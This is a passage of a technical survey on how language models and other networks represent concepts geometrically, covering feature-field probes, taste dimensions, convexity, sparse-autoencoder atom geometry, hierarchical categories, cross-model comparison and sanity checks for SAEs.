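An ordinary linear probe multiplies an activation vector by one fixed direction and gives one number, such as the most likely position of an object. A network may instead represent a whole function, such as how likely the object is to be at each position. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call this a *feature field* and propose *linear field probing* to find it. The probe has a direction φ(z) for every point z of the space, and the value at z is

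f(z) = φ(z) · x

As z varies, φ(z) traces a curve or surface in activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this curve or surface determines exactly which functions a linear readout can represent.

For example, suppose a network has to represent its belief about an angle θ, and φ(θ) is (cos θ, sin θ). The activation vector (1, 0) gives f(θ) = cos θ, which has one peak, at 0 degrees. Every other vector except the origin also gives one peak, with a trough on the opposite side, so no vector can represent a belief split equally between 0 and 180 degrees. If φ(θ) also has the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives cos 2θ, which has peaks at both angles.

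On a suitable field, a vector halfway between two concepts would therefore show one peak if it represents an intermediate value and two peaks if it represents uncertainty.

Yocum and colleagues tested the method on fields over spaces with several topologies and report evidence that such fields emerge in transformers, the networks behind current language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies the method to a language model that has to infer the distribution from which a series of numbers was drawn. The researchers fixed the standard deviation at 100 and trained probes at every layer to recognise nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes separated the means at all layers, and their directions changed smoothly as the mean increased. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* lists two further signs of a field: a blend of the probes for two neighbouring means should work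 for a mean in between, and a probe should transfer only to nearby means.

These signs are useful because nine unrelated directions could separate nine classes without showing any of the other signs. But the experiment tests a narrower claim than the general theory. The researchers found an ordered family of probes for one parameter that they varied, in a distribution whose shape they chose. Some smoothness is also expected from the inputs, since numbers drawn with a mean of 300 look much like numbers drawn with a mean of 350.

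### Foods in order of sweetness

Work that takes Gärdenfors's theory literally starts from quality dimensions that people already use. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023), in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, chose taste because its dimensions are well established and linear. They used ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. Twelve assessors with 55 hours of training rated the foods over eight months.

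To rank the foods by sweetness, Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 would continue "[food] tastes" with "sweet". For the largest GPT-3 model, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.55 for sweetness and 0.63 for saltiness, but only 0.27 for bitterness. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on common properties of things, scored 0.69 for sweetness. GPT-3's rankings were sometimes badly wrong. It ranked crackers with Nutella 324th for sweetness, while the assessors ranked them 5th, and it ranked a blue cheese 61st, while the assessors ranked it 584th. This is probably because people seldom write down what everybody knows, which makes the probability of a phrase a poor measure of the property.

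These results are now mainly of historical interest, because even GPT-4 did much better on physical properties in the same study. It correctly judged which of two objects was larger or taller 99.1% of the time, though the team had to correct its lists by hand. The approach also measures what a model writes, so it does not show how any layer arranges the foods.

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, move from the output to the activation vectors. To obtain a vector for a banana, they ask a model to describe "food item banana" in one word and take the vector at the last token. They could then find a direction for sweetness by subtracting the average vector of some foods that are not sweet from the average of some that are. But if banana were the only sweet example, the direction might stand for yellow. They therefore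 use the vector for a description of a typical sweet food:

sweetness of banana = vector("food item banana") · vector("a very sweet food")

In an unmodified Llama 3 8B, this ordered only 53.5% of food pairs correctly, averaged over the six taste dimensions, compared with 50% for guessing. Descriptions such as "a very sweet food" lie in a different part of activation space from food names.

Kumar and colleagues brought the two together by fine-tuning. GPT-4o generated 123 properties, such as "long river", with seven examples of each and four descriptions that do not fit. If c is the average vector of the examples, f₀ the vector of the right description and f₁ to f₄ those of the wrong ones, training minimises

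−log[exp(f₀ · c / T) / (exp(f₀ · c / T) + … + exp(f₄ · c / T))]

The constant T sets how sharply the formula distinguishes between the descriptions. If f₀ · c / T is 2 and the other four products are 0, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. The loss falls as the right description moves closer to the examples relative to the wrong ones.

After this training, accuracy on taste rose to 72.4%. Adding a second objective, which ranks rocks, odours and pieces of music by human ratings, raised it only to 72.6%. The best model that compared foods two at a time reached 71.9%, so the new method gained little accuracy, but it gives each food a coordinate without comparing every pair. For sweetness, the coordinates had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings. The clearest errors were on foods in the middle of the scale, such as coffee with sugar, which the model placed much too high. Bitterness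 remained the weakest dimension, at about 61%.

The jump from 53.5% to 72.4% after fine-tuning shows that the original model already contained much of the relevant information, since it could hardly have learned the taste of 590 foods from 123 properties. But fine-tuning produced the alignment between foods and descriptions, so the map describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

The method also represents each quality dimension as one direction. This suits sweetness but not hue, which has no extreme that a prototype could describe. Kumar and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether distances in the resulting six-dimensional taste space match human judgements of similarity, although Gärdenfors's theory is mainly about such distances.

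### Testing convexity

In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) argue that convex categories are easier to learn and make communication more effective. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks represent classes as convex regions. They studied networks for images, wrist movements, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and blood cells, each with 4 to 1,000 classes. The region for a class consists of the activation vectors that the network assigns to that class. For networks that had not yet been fine-tuned, a linear classifier trained on the last layer made these assignments.

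They used two measures:

- For *Euclidean convexity*, they took two vectors from the same class and ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, then ran each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that the network assigns to the same class.
- For *graph convexity*, they linked every vector to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route between two vectors of a class. If three of the four vectors along the route belong to the class, the score is 0.75.

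Stretching the axes keeps straight lines straight, so it doesn't affect Euclidean convexity, but it can change graph convexity by changing which vectors are neighbours.

Both scores were well above those for random classes in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally raised them. Random classes are a weak baseline, though, because their average graph score is about 1 divided by the number of classes, and almost any layer that groups its classes would exceed that. Only the earlier layers provide a real test of Euclidean convexity, because a high score is guaranteed at the last layer. The final classifier's scores change at a constant rate along a straight line, so if "cat" scores higher than "dog" at both ends, it also does in between.

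Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning were also easier to recognise afterwards. Tětková and colleagues call the association strong, but the correlations were 0.24 for Euclidean and 0.22 for graph convexity, so convexity accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also reports a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behaviour in vision models. Lars Kai Hansen led the first study, which later appeared in *Nature Communications*. He says in *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) that convexity "might be a fundamental property" of learning in machines. The evidence better supports the claim that convexity is common.

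### Convex regions and curved concepts

Widespread convexity may be compatible with the finding that many concepts lie on curves. The Euclidean score concerns a region of activation space that a classifier marks out, and this region can contain many vectors that no input produces. The straight line between two points on a curve usually leaves the curve, but it can still stay inside the region.

On the hue ring (cos θ, sin θ), suppose that pure red is at 0 degrees and that "red" covers all hues within 45 degrees of it. The midpoint between the ends of this arc, (0.71, 0), lies inside the ring, so it is not a hue. A model that classifies by angle still labels it red, because the region it labels red is a wedge, and a wedge narrower than 180 degrees is convex.

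Ripples can break this agreement. If the layer stores the hue at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2, the midpoint between the two ends of red is (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). This midpoint is at right angles to pure red, and the hues most similar to it are about 55 degrees from pure red on either side, outside the red region. Red would therefore not count as convex under a readout that picks the most similar hue, but it would under one that uses only the first two coordinates. Graph convexity holds regardless of the readout, because the route along the curve passes through pure red.

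The two measures can also disagree in the other direction when a class consists of two separate clusters with nothing between them. Straight lines between the clusters can stay within the class's region even though the shortest route through the data passes through other classes or does not exist. In the networks that Tětková and colleagues studied, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57, so they are related but not interchangeable. For a curved concept, graph convexity is closer to Gärdenfors's idea that anything between two reds is red, because it defines "between" by the vectors that real inputs produce.

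### Structure that nobody proposed

All these methods are open to van Fraassen's argument from a bad lot. SMDS chooses the best of seven shapes, none of which is the rippled curve for character positions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Run on those positions, it would still choose one of the seven. Human ratings restrict the search even further. A probe may be able to read sweetness from a layer that arranges foods mainly by cuisine, or by something that people have no word for, and a comparison with taste ratings would not reveal this. The convexity studies likewise took their classes from datasets that people had labelled.

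One argument for these methods is that a stated hypothesis can be refuted. For example, a straight line fitted the dates worse than a circle, and a flat map fitted the cities worse than a sphere. A researcher who first finds a cloud of points and then looks for a meaning has much more freedom to find one. The strength of this argument depends on whether the hypothesis could have failed. A ring of four seasons can fit a layer in which the seasons have no order, and no result could contradict convexity at the last layer.

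Tiblias and colleagues suggest that researchers should propose new shapes when none of those tested clearly fits best. An unsupervised featurizer can supply candidates that nobody would have thought of. To test a candidate fairly, researchers would then have to fix the shape and its distances before looking at new data, and leave some of the concept's values out of the fitting. For a ring of months, for example, they could fit W to ten months and check whether the other two fall where they belong on the ring.

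## Maps of many concepts and their relations

A ring of months, however carefully tested, is the shape of only one concept, while Räz asked about all the concepts in a layer together. A map of them would have to include every concept that matters, put each in the right place and show how they are related. Researchers have mostly worked on these three problems separately.

### Whether a set of concepts is complete

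Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of the information behind a classifier's predictions a set of concepts retains. Each concept is a direction in one layer. For every part of an input, such as a patch of an image, they measure how far the activation vector extends along each direction and set readings below a threshold to zero. A small network then tries to rebuild the layer from these readings alone, and the later layers of the original network, left unchanged, make a prediction from the result. The completeness score is

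η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

A network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative was right 90% of the time. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, so predictions made from them alone were right about 89% of the time. The passages closest to two of the concepts were mostly critical, using words such as "worst" and "awful", and those closest to the other two were mostly favourable. However, the small network received four readings for every stretch of ten words, so it had more than four numbers per review.

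Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts. Suppose a network outputs yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the output, so each concept alone has a completeness score of 0, but the pair scores 1. TCAV could miss both concepts because it assumes that more of a concept pushes the output steadily in one direction.

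For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the accuracy in the formula reduces to the accuracy of the best guess from the concept. If 20% of reviews contain the word "awful", and the network classifies 90% of those as negative and 60% of the rest as positive, the best guesses are right in 0.18 + 0.48, or 66%, of cases. This version counts agreement with the network, whereas Yeh and colleagues' formula counts correct labels, so a set of concepts can score 1 even when the predictions made from it contain different mistakes from the network's. If both are right 90% of the time, they can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

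A complete set of concepts can also be meaningless to people. Suppose we have one reading for fur and another for horns. We can recover both from their sum and difference, so these two mixtures are as complete as the original readings if no threshold interferes, but neither is a concept anyone would recognise. Yeh and colleagues prove that principal components maximise a version of the completeness score under very strict conditions, and principal components seldom have a clear meaning. In a more extreme case, a single direction just before the output of the film-review network separates positive from negative reviews. That direction would be complete, but we would learn from it only what the network predicts.

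Yeh and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which favours concepts that lie close to their most typical examples and far from each other. They tested it on artificial pictures containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Graduate students who looked at the typical examples identified all five, while the average for other methods ranged from 2.75 to 3.9. They suggest that if a set of concepts scores highly but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

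The score measures how much a map leaves out, but only relative to a task. A set of concepts that is complete for telling 50 animals apart may omit the colour of the sky, even if the layer represents it. The score is also the same for any arrangement of the concepts, because it depends only on what one can compute from their readings.

### The cloud of dictionary atoms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives thousands of atoms, each a point in activation space. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) argues that the positions of these points matter and that superposition does not explain them. In the usual account of superposition, the positions hardly matter because any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for structure in these positions at three scales, using the language model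 Gemma 2 2B.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. If a layer stores the relation between a country and its capital as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern. They calculated the differences between pairs of atoms and grouped similar differences, but found mostly noise. Most of the parallelograms were also poor when they used the model's own activation vectors for pairs of words with a known relation. In the first layer, the differences between these vectors varied most with how much the words' last tokens differed in length.

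Differences in word length can hide a relation. In a simplified example, one axis records whether a word names a capital and another records its number of letters. The step from Switzerland to Bern is (1, −7), and the step from Iceland to Reykjavik is (1, 2). Their cosine is −0.82, so they point in roughly opposite directions, although both include the same change from country to capital.

To remove such distractions, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate known groups while keeping the members of each group close together. The parallelograms became much clearer, though some improvement was bound to happen because the analysis receives the groups in advance. In the abstract, they attribute the parallelograms to the "concept universe" of SAEs, but the clear examples come from activation vectors.

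At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether atoms that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They used one SAE with about 16,000 atoms from layer 12, and recorded which atoms were active in each block of 256 tokens from 50,000 documents. The measure that worked best was the *phi coefficient*:

φ = (both × neither − only first × only second) / √(first × not first × second × not second)

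Each word stands for the number of blocks in which it applies. If two atoms are active together in 8 of 100 blocks, each is active alone in 2, and neither is active in 88, φ is 700/900, or about 0.78. Bhalla and colleagues also use joint activity to compute their Ising couplings, but their aim is to find atoms that share a manifold. Joint activity within blocks of 256 tokens mainly captures a shared topic.

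They divided the atoms into groups they call lobes, using these values but not the atoms' directions. With two lobes, one was most active in code and mathematics and the other in ordinary English. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues used two tests to link the lobes to geometry. The first compared the lobes with groups formed only from the cosines between atoms. The result was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled group labels. The second trained a linear classifier to predict an atom's lobe from its direction, and tested it on atoms held back from training. The result was 74 standard deviations above a baseline that replaced the atoms with random directions.

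With 16,000 atoms, even a weak link between topic and direction can be many standard deviations from chance, so such figures rule out luck but do not measure how closely the two agree. The baselines also assume no structure at all, so beating them shows that the atoms' directions carry information about topic, not that the lobes are natural divisions of the layer.

For the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how widely the whole cloud of atoms spreads in each direction. In a cloud without structure, the spread would be about equal in all directions. Instead, it falls off as a power of the direction's rank, and most steeply in the middle layers:

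| Layer | Exponent | Variance along the 100th direction, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 33% |
| 12 | −0.47 | 11% |
| 24 | −0.25 | 32% |

The last column follows from the exponents. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. This would support Räz's premise that concepts compete for room. But the curve is much flatter for the model's activation vectors than for the atoms, so part of the effect may come from the SAE.

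They also measured clustering by how far the cloud's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian cloud with the same spread. A larger shortfall means more clustering. They describe the middle layers as strongly clustered, but this conflicts with the smaller shortfall they report there.

### Categories and right angles

The lobes show which concepts share a topic, but not whether one concept includes another. Park, Choe and colleagues addressed inclusion in their 2025 paper on categories, which deals with a language model's output vectors. Suppose that a vector ℓ_animal makes the model more likely to name an animal without favouring any particular animal. Its product with the output vectors for "dog", "owl" and "trout" must then be the same, so it must be at right angles to the differences between them. Park and colleagues derive several relations from this idea, among them

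ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals is perpendicular to the vector for animals in general. For example, ℓ_animal could be (1, 0, 0, 0), with mammals at (1, 1, 0, 0), birds at (1, 0, 1, 0) and fish at (1, 0, 0, 1).

The vectors for a set of exclusive categories should also form a *simplex*, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a summary of the same work, gives the condition that the model must be able to assign the categories any probabilities. If four categories formed a square instead, its two diagonals would have the same midpoint, so for any text the scores of one opposite pair would have the same sum as the scores of the other. The model could then never make both categories in one pair likely and both in the other unlikely, a restriction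 that a tetrahedron removes.

Park and colleagues tested the theory by estimating vectors in Gemma 2B for concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The final version of the paper adds results for LLaMA-3.

Golechha and colleagues, who obtained the same right angles for random categories, explain them with an invented vocabulary of six words, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Park and colleagues first whiten the output vectors, so that they vary equally in every direction. With six words in six dimensions, whitening puts the words at right angles to each other, whatever they mean. Now call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If every word has length 1, ℓ_lant is a and ℓ_blegg is the average of a, b and c. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum, for which the relation fails, but Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a vector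 requires the average.) Then

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The invented hierarchy therefore passes the test perfectly. Gemma 2B has more words than dimensions (2,048), so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the relation still holds approximately. The simplices are also unsurprising, because four points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a tetrahedron.

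Comparing true parents with shuffled ones does not help. If we wrongly make "blegg" the parent of d, the cosine between ℓ_blegg and ℓ_d − ℓ_blegg is −0.5, whereas it is 0 for the true parent. Real and shuffled pairs thus differ sharply even in a vocabulary without meaning, because the words used to estimate the child were among those used to estimate the true parent.

### A hierarchy from word counts

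A better test needs a prediction that fails for bleggs. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive such a prediction from how often words occur near each other. They take the symmetry theorem that explains rings of months and extend it to trees. They assume that how often two words co-occur depends only on their distance in WordNet, and that closer words co-occur more often.

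Take four words, and suppose that the table of co-occurrence has 4 for a word with itself, 2 for flower with tree and for bird with fish, and 1 for every other pair. The products of the following vectors reproduce the table exactly:

| Word | Shared part | Plant or animal | Flower or tree | Bird or fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1.41 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bird | 1.41 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
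| Fish | 1.41 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The split between plants and animals is the strongest, because the squares in its column add up to 4, compared with 2 for each finer split. Park and colleagues' right angles also appear. The average of flower and tree, (1.41, 1, 0, 0), is at right angles to flower minus this average, (0, 0, 1, 0).

Nava and Wyart prove that the broad splits come first in any binary tree with branches of equal length, as long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. In the invented vocabulary of bleggs, all words have zero similarity to each other, so no split is stronger than another. The order of the splits is therefore a real test, unlike the right angles.

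They ran it on trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For each tree, they compared the k strongest directions among the word vectors with the k directions the theory predicts. The alignment is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, and k/15 on average if they are unrelated. Word2vec embeddings and Gemma 2B's output vectors both aligned far better than shuffled words did. This held with and without whitening, so whitening cannot explain it. Golechha and colleagues are right that the original tests show very little, but the hierarchy does seem to be in Gemma's output vectors.

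Nava and Wyart also reproduced the right angles from co-occurrence alone. They conclude that the geometry may serve a function in the model "but is not driven by it". The evidence supports the weaker claim that the geometry can arise without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their proof covers embeddings like those of word2vec, and for Gemma they show only that the geometry matches. They also left out ambiguous words and could not reliably test deeper trees.

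All these results concern output vectors and words that are single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that this excludes relations such as the one between Babe Ruth and baseball players, and they study hierarchies in intermediate layers instead. According to Nava and Wyart, a linear transformation in these layers can predict the vector of a broader concept from that of a narrower one. This treats inclusion as an operation that maps one concept to another, rather than as a fixed angle between them.

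### Comparing the maps of two models

A map that describes only the accidents of one training run is of limited interest, so Yao and colleagues asked for evidence that distances are stable across runs. To compare two models, one can give both the same list of words, tabulate the similarities between all pairs of words in each model, and compare the tables. The models can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, because they may have different numbers of units and their axes do not correspond.

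A common measure is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). It first shifts each model's vectors so that their average is zero. It then multiplies matching entries of the two tables, adds up the results, and divides by a factor that gives identical tables a score of 1. Rotating a model's axes or scaling them all equally doesn't change the score. If two models arrange the four seasons in a ring, and one ring is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, the CKA is 1. If spring and summer then swap places in one ring, the CKA falls to 0.5, all of which comes from each season's similarity with itself. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) therefore uses a corrected version that leaves out these self-similarities.

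The comparison covered 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. About 300 words each appeared in prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word, and in five variants that asked about the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. For most pairs of models, CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching depths, with a modest drop near the final layers. A test of how a single concept varies across contexts, using 40 other concepts in 100 Wikipedia passages each, gave a similar result.

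Models trained on similar texts might agree in this way without any deeper similarity. So Hu and colleagues compared the models with two sets of word embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, and also scrambled the words among the prompts. Agreement between language models in real contexts was clearly higher than under any of these conditions. The models therefore share more than simple word counts, at least as those two kinds of embedding capture them. Two models with a score of 0.7 can still differ greatly, because CKA, like principal component analysis, gives little weight to a concept that adds little variance.

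The study's more original result is about how context changes a concept's vector. For about 1,000 words, Hu and colleagues subtracted each word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in each of the other five prompts. These shifts had no common direction, since the strongest direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of their variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones. The correlations were weak to moderate, between −0.21 and −0.41 in the four models shown.

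To test whether models share these shifts, Hu and colleagues predicted a held-out word's shift in one model from similarities between shifts in another. Suppose that in Qwen2.5 7B the shift of "owl" has a cosine of 0.8 with the shift of "hawk" and 0.2 with that of "spoon". If "hawk" shifts by (1, 0) and "spoon" by (0, 1) in Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction for "owl" in Llama is (0.8, 0.2). The study used 80% of the words to predict the other 20%. For all three target models, the predictions matched the true shifts in both size and direction better than shuffled weights or random vectors did, both of which scored close to zero. Those baselines are weak. Weights from word2vec would have shown whether Qwen's similarities add anything to ordinary similarity of meaning.

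Shifts in more capable models were also more similar to those in Qwen2.5 32B. Agreement correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but at only 0.31 with model size. However, the comparison includes smaller Qwen models, several of which have high scores, so shared training data may account for part of the correlation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate capability from data quality.

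### Exclusion, inference and composition

None of these studies combines broad coverage of a conceptual space with labelled relations. Li and colleagues include every atom of a dictionary but divide the atoms into only two or three regions. Nava and Wyart recover detailed relations, but in trees of 15 words that they selected with the help of WordNet. Hu and colleagues compare hundreds of words across many models but do not identify what makes any two words similar. Their words come from a list, so the comparison leaves out concepts that have no name. Some relations are missing from all of the studies.

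Measures of joint activity can barely distinguish rare concepts that exclude each other from rare concepts that are unrelated. If two atoms are each active in one block out of 100 and never in the same one, their phi coefficient is −0.01, compared with an expected 0 for two unrelated atoms. Park and colleagues' simplices do represent exclusive categories, but the researchers decide beforehand which categories are exclusive.

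Symmetric measures such as cosines and phi coefficients do not capture the direction of an inference. Suppose that 10 of 100 pictures show cats, all of them furry, and that 40 others show furry things that are not cats. One can infer "fur" from "cat" with certainty, but "cat" from "fur" only 20% of the time. The phi coefficient is 0.33 either way. One could calculate both percentages from the same counts, but they would describe the pictures rather than the network's inferences. A network might register cats and fur together without ever using one to infer the other. Räz counts such inferential relations as part of what a concept means, so by his definition a map without them is incomplete even if it includes every concept. Park and colleagues' condition distinguishes parent from child, but it covers only strict inclusion, so it cannot represent the fact that cats usually have fur.

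Combinations of concepts are even harder to map. If a layer added a direction for "stone" to a direction for "lion", the sum would extend as far along "lion" as the vector for a living animal does, even though a stone lion has no appetite and cannot roar. A map that gives each word a position has no position for "stone lion" and no rule for finding one. The shifts that Hu and colleagues measured come closest to such a rule because they record how a context moves a concept, but their prompts cover only single words, not combinations.

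## Tests against known answers, chance and other methods

Most methods that look for concepts without labels learn by rebuilding activation vectors, and researchers usually report how well the rebuilt vectors match the originals. The common measure is R², or explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the original vectors. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing the average vector every time scores 0.

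A high R² is weak evidence that a map is right, because a layer's own units reconstruct every vector exactly, and they are the description researchers wanted to improve on. Allowing only a few active atoms rules out that solution but leaves many others.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE), each with 3,200 atoms and the right number of active atoms. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types reached an R² of about 0.67. In one of these three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions, perhaps because it limits the active atoms more strictly.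 In a more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types then reached an R² of 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%. Nearly all the directions found were common ones.

That space is unusually crowded, with a fifth as many active directions as dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a less crowded one, with an average of 34 active directions in 768 dimensions. Good reconstruction still did not go with good recovery of the true directions. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first atoms must reconstruct the vector without the rest, matched the true directions best but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their atoms one after another, improved their reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the directions themselves.

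R² is also a poor way to compare methods of different sizes. Fel and colleagues found that R² rose whenever they gave a block-sparse featurizer (BSF) more blocks, more active blocks or more directions per block.

### Planting the answer

A more direct test is to plant concepts in artificial vectors and check whether a method finds them. Fel and colleagues planted 128 concepts in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, each in a random subspace. Every vector was the sum of points from four concepts. The dimensions of the subspaces add up to nearly twice those of the whole space, so this test involved superposition, unlike the one with 48 manifolds.

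Each planted concept was matched to the block whose activity best predicted its presence. The score was how much of the concept's contribution that block alone reconstructed. An oracle that knew the active subspaces scored 0.99.

| Method | R² as published | R² after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three variants) | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMIXAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
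| Mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repaired SMIXAE allowed negative coordinates and selected units by their norm. The repaired MFA added its subspaces together instead of averaging them.

The SAE's score of 0.53 means that no small group of atoms represented the whole concept, though the full dictionary may still have reconstructed it well. Fel and colleagues allowed the SAE negative coefficients and as many atoms per concept as the concept has ambient dimensions, so two atoms would have been enough for a circle. Training spread each circle over more atoms than that, and the score excluded the extra ones.

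The test is also partly circular, because Fel and colleagues made the data exactly as BSFs assume, by adding up points from a few low-dimensional subspaces. The concepts were equally common and occurred independently, without noise. Each method ran at its best settings. For one BSF, these were four active blocks of four directions, enough for four concepts of at most three dimensions each. The result is good evidence that BSFs can find this kind of structure where it exists, but it gives no evidence that real layers have it. MFA would probably have had the advantage on data that matched its assumption of one region per vector.

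A test of this kind can still rule out methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when every concept really is a direction is unlikely to work in a language model. None of the SAEs they tried got a perfect score.

Their benchmark also includes complications that the curved shapes lacked. It has 16,384 concepts, four times the recommended number of atoms, and some concepts are far more common than others. About two thirds of the concepts belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and only one sibling can be active at a time. Concepts are also correlated, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE with too few active atoms mixes correlated concepts even if their directions are perpendicular. However, every concept is a single direction.

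A fairer benchmark would combine curved concepts with these complications, include data that fit the assumptions of each competing method, and not supply the number of active concepts. To be useful for studying conceptual spaces, it would also need to score how well methods recover relations between concepts. Fel and colleagues placed their concepts at random and drew them independently, so their data had no structure beyond the shapes of the individual concepts.

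### Networks with a known task

Tests with planted vectors have a certain answer but don't use a real network. Researchers can test methods on a real network by using one trained on a board game, where they know the position of every piece after every move. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study of chess in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from networks with random weights. They caution that games differ from language, where most concepts are rare. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once), may not be rare.

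A researcher can know the task without knowing how the network represents it. In the Othello network, for example, the pieces are much easier to read as the current player's and the opponent's than as black and white. A researcher who took black and white as the known answer would have wrongly rejected a good method.

Räz proposes synthetic data sets with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the classes. For example, a set of artificial animals would have labels for body parts and textures, concepts that might re-emerge in the hidden layers. He compares this to physics, where researchers train networks on simulated data and can check for properties such as the conservation of energy. He expects the main difficulty to be devising a principled system of labels.

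The labels would describe only the pictures, though, so if a method finds no "horns", it may have missed them, or the network may never have learned them. One could narrow this down by making the classes depend only on horns and stripes. A network that classifies correctly must then have equivalent information somewhere, although it could store the sum and difference of the two instead of each separately. The rendered scenes that Fel and colleagues used for lighting have the same limit, because the true brightness is known but the network may not represent it.

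### Chance

Among tens of thousands of atoms, some will fit almost any concept by chance. Researchers can measure how much of the fit is due to chance by randomising one part of the analysis and running it again.

| Baseline | What is random | What beating it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which vector belongs to which concept | The labels fit the layer better than by coincidence |
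| Random directions | Part or all of the featurizer | Learning the directions helped |
| Untrained network | The network's weights | Training the network created the structure |

The first baseline, chance, is harder to beat when there are fewer labels. Seven days can be arranged in a ring in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so a random arrangement would match the calendar order once in 360 times. Four seasons have only three possible orders, so a random arrangement would be correct a third of the time.

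Random directions have embarrassed several measures. Random categories passed the right-angle test for hierarchies, for example. Korznikov and colleagues made random versions of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, the atoms stayed at their random starting directions. In another, the weights that decide when an atom is active stayed random. In a third, atoms could move during training, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The paper's headline comparison sets its baselines against fully trained SAEs:

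| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept from a few atoms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

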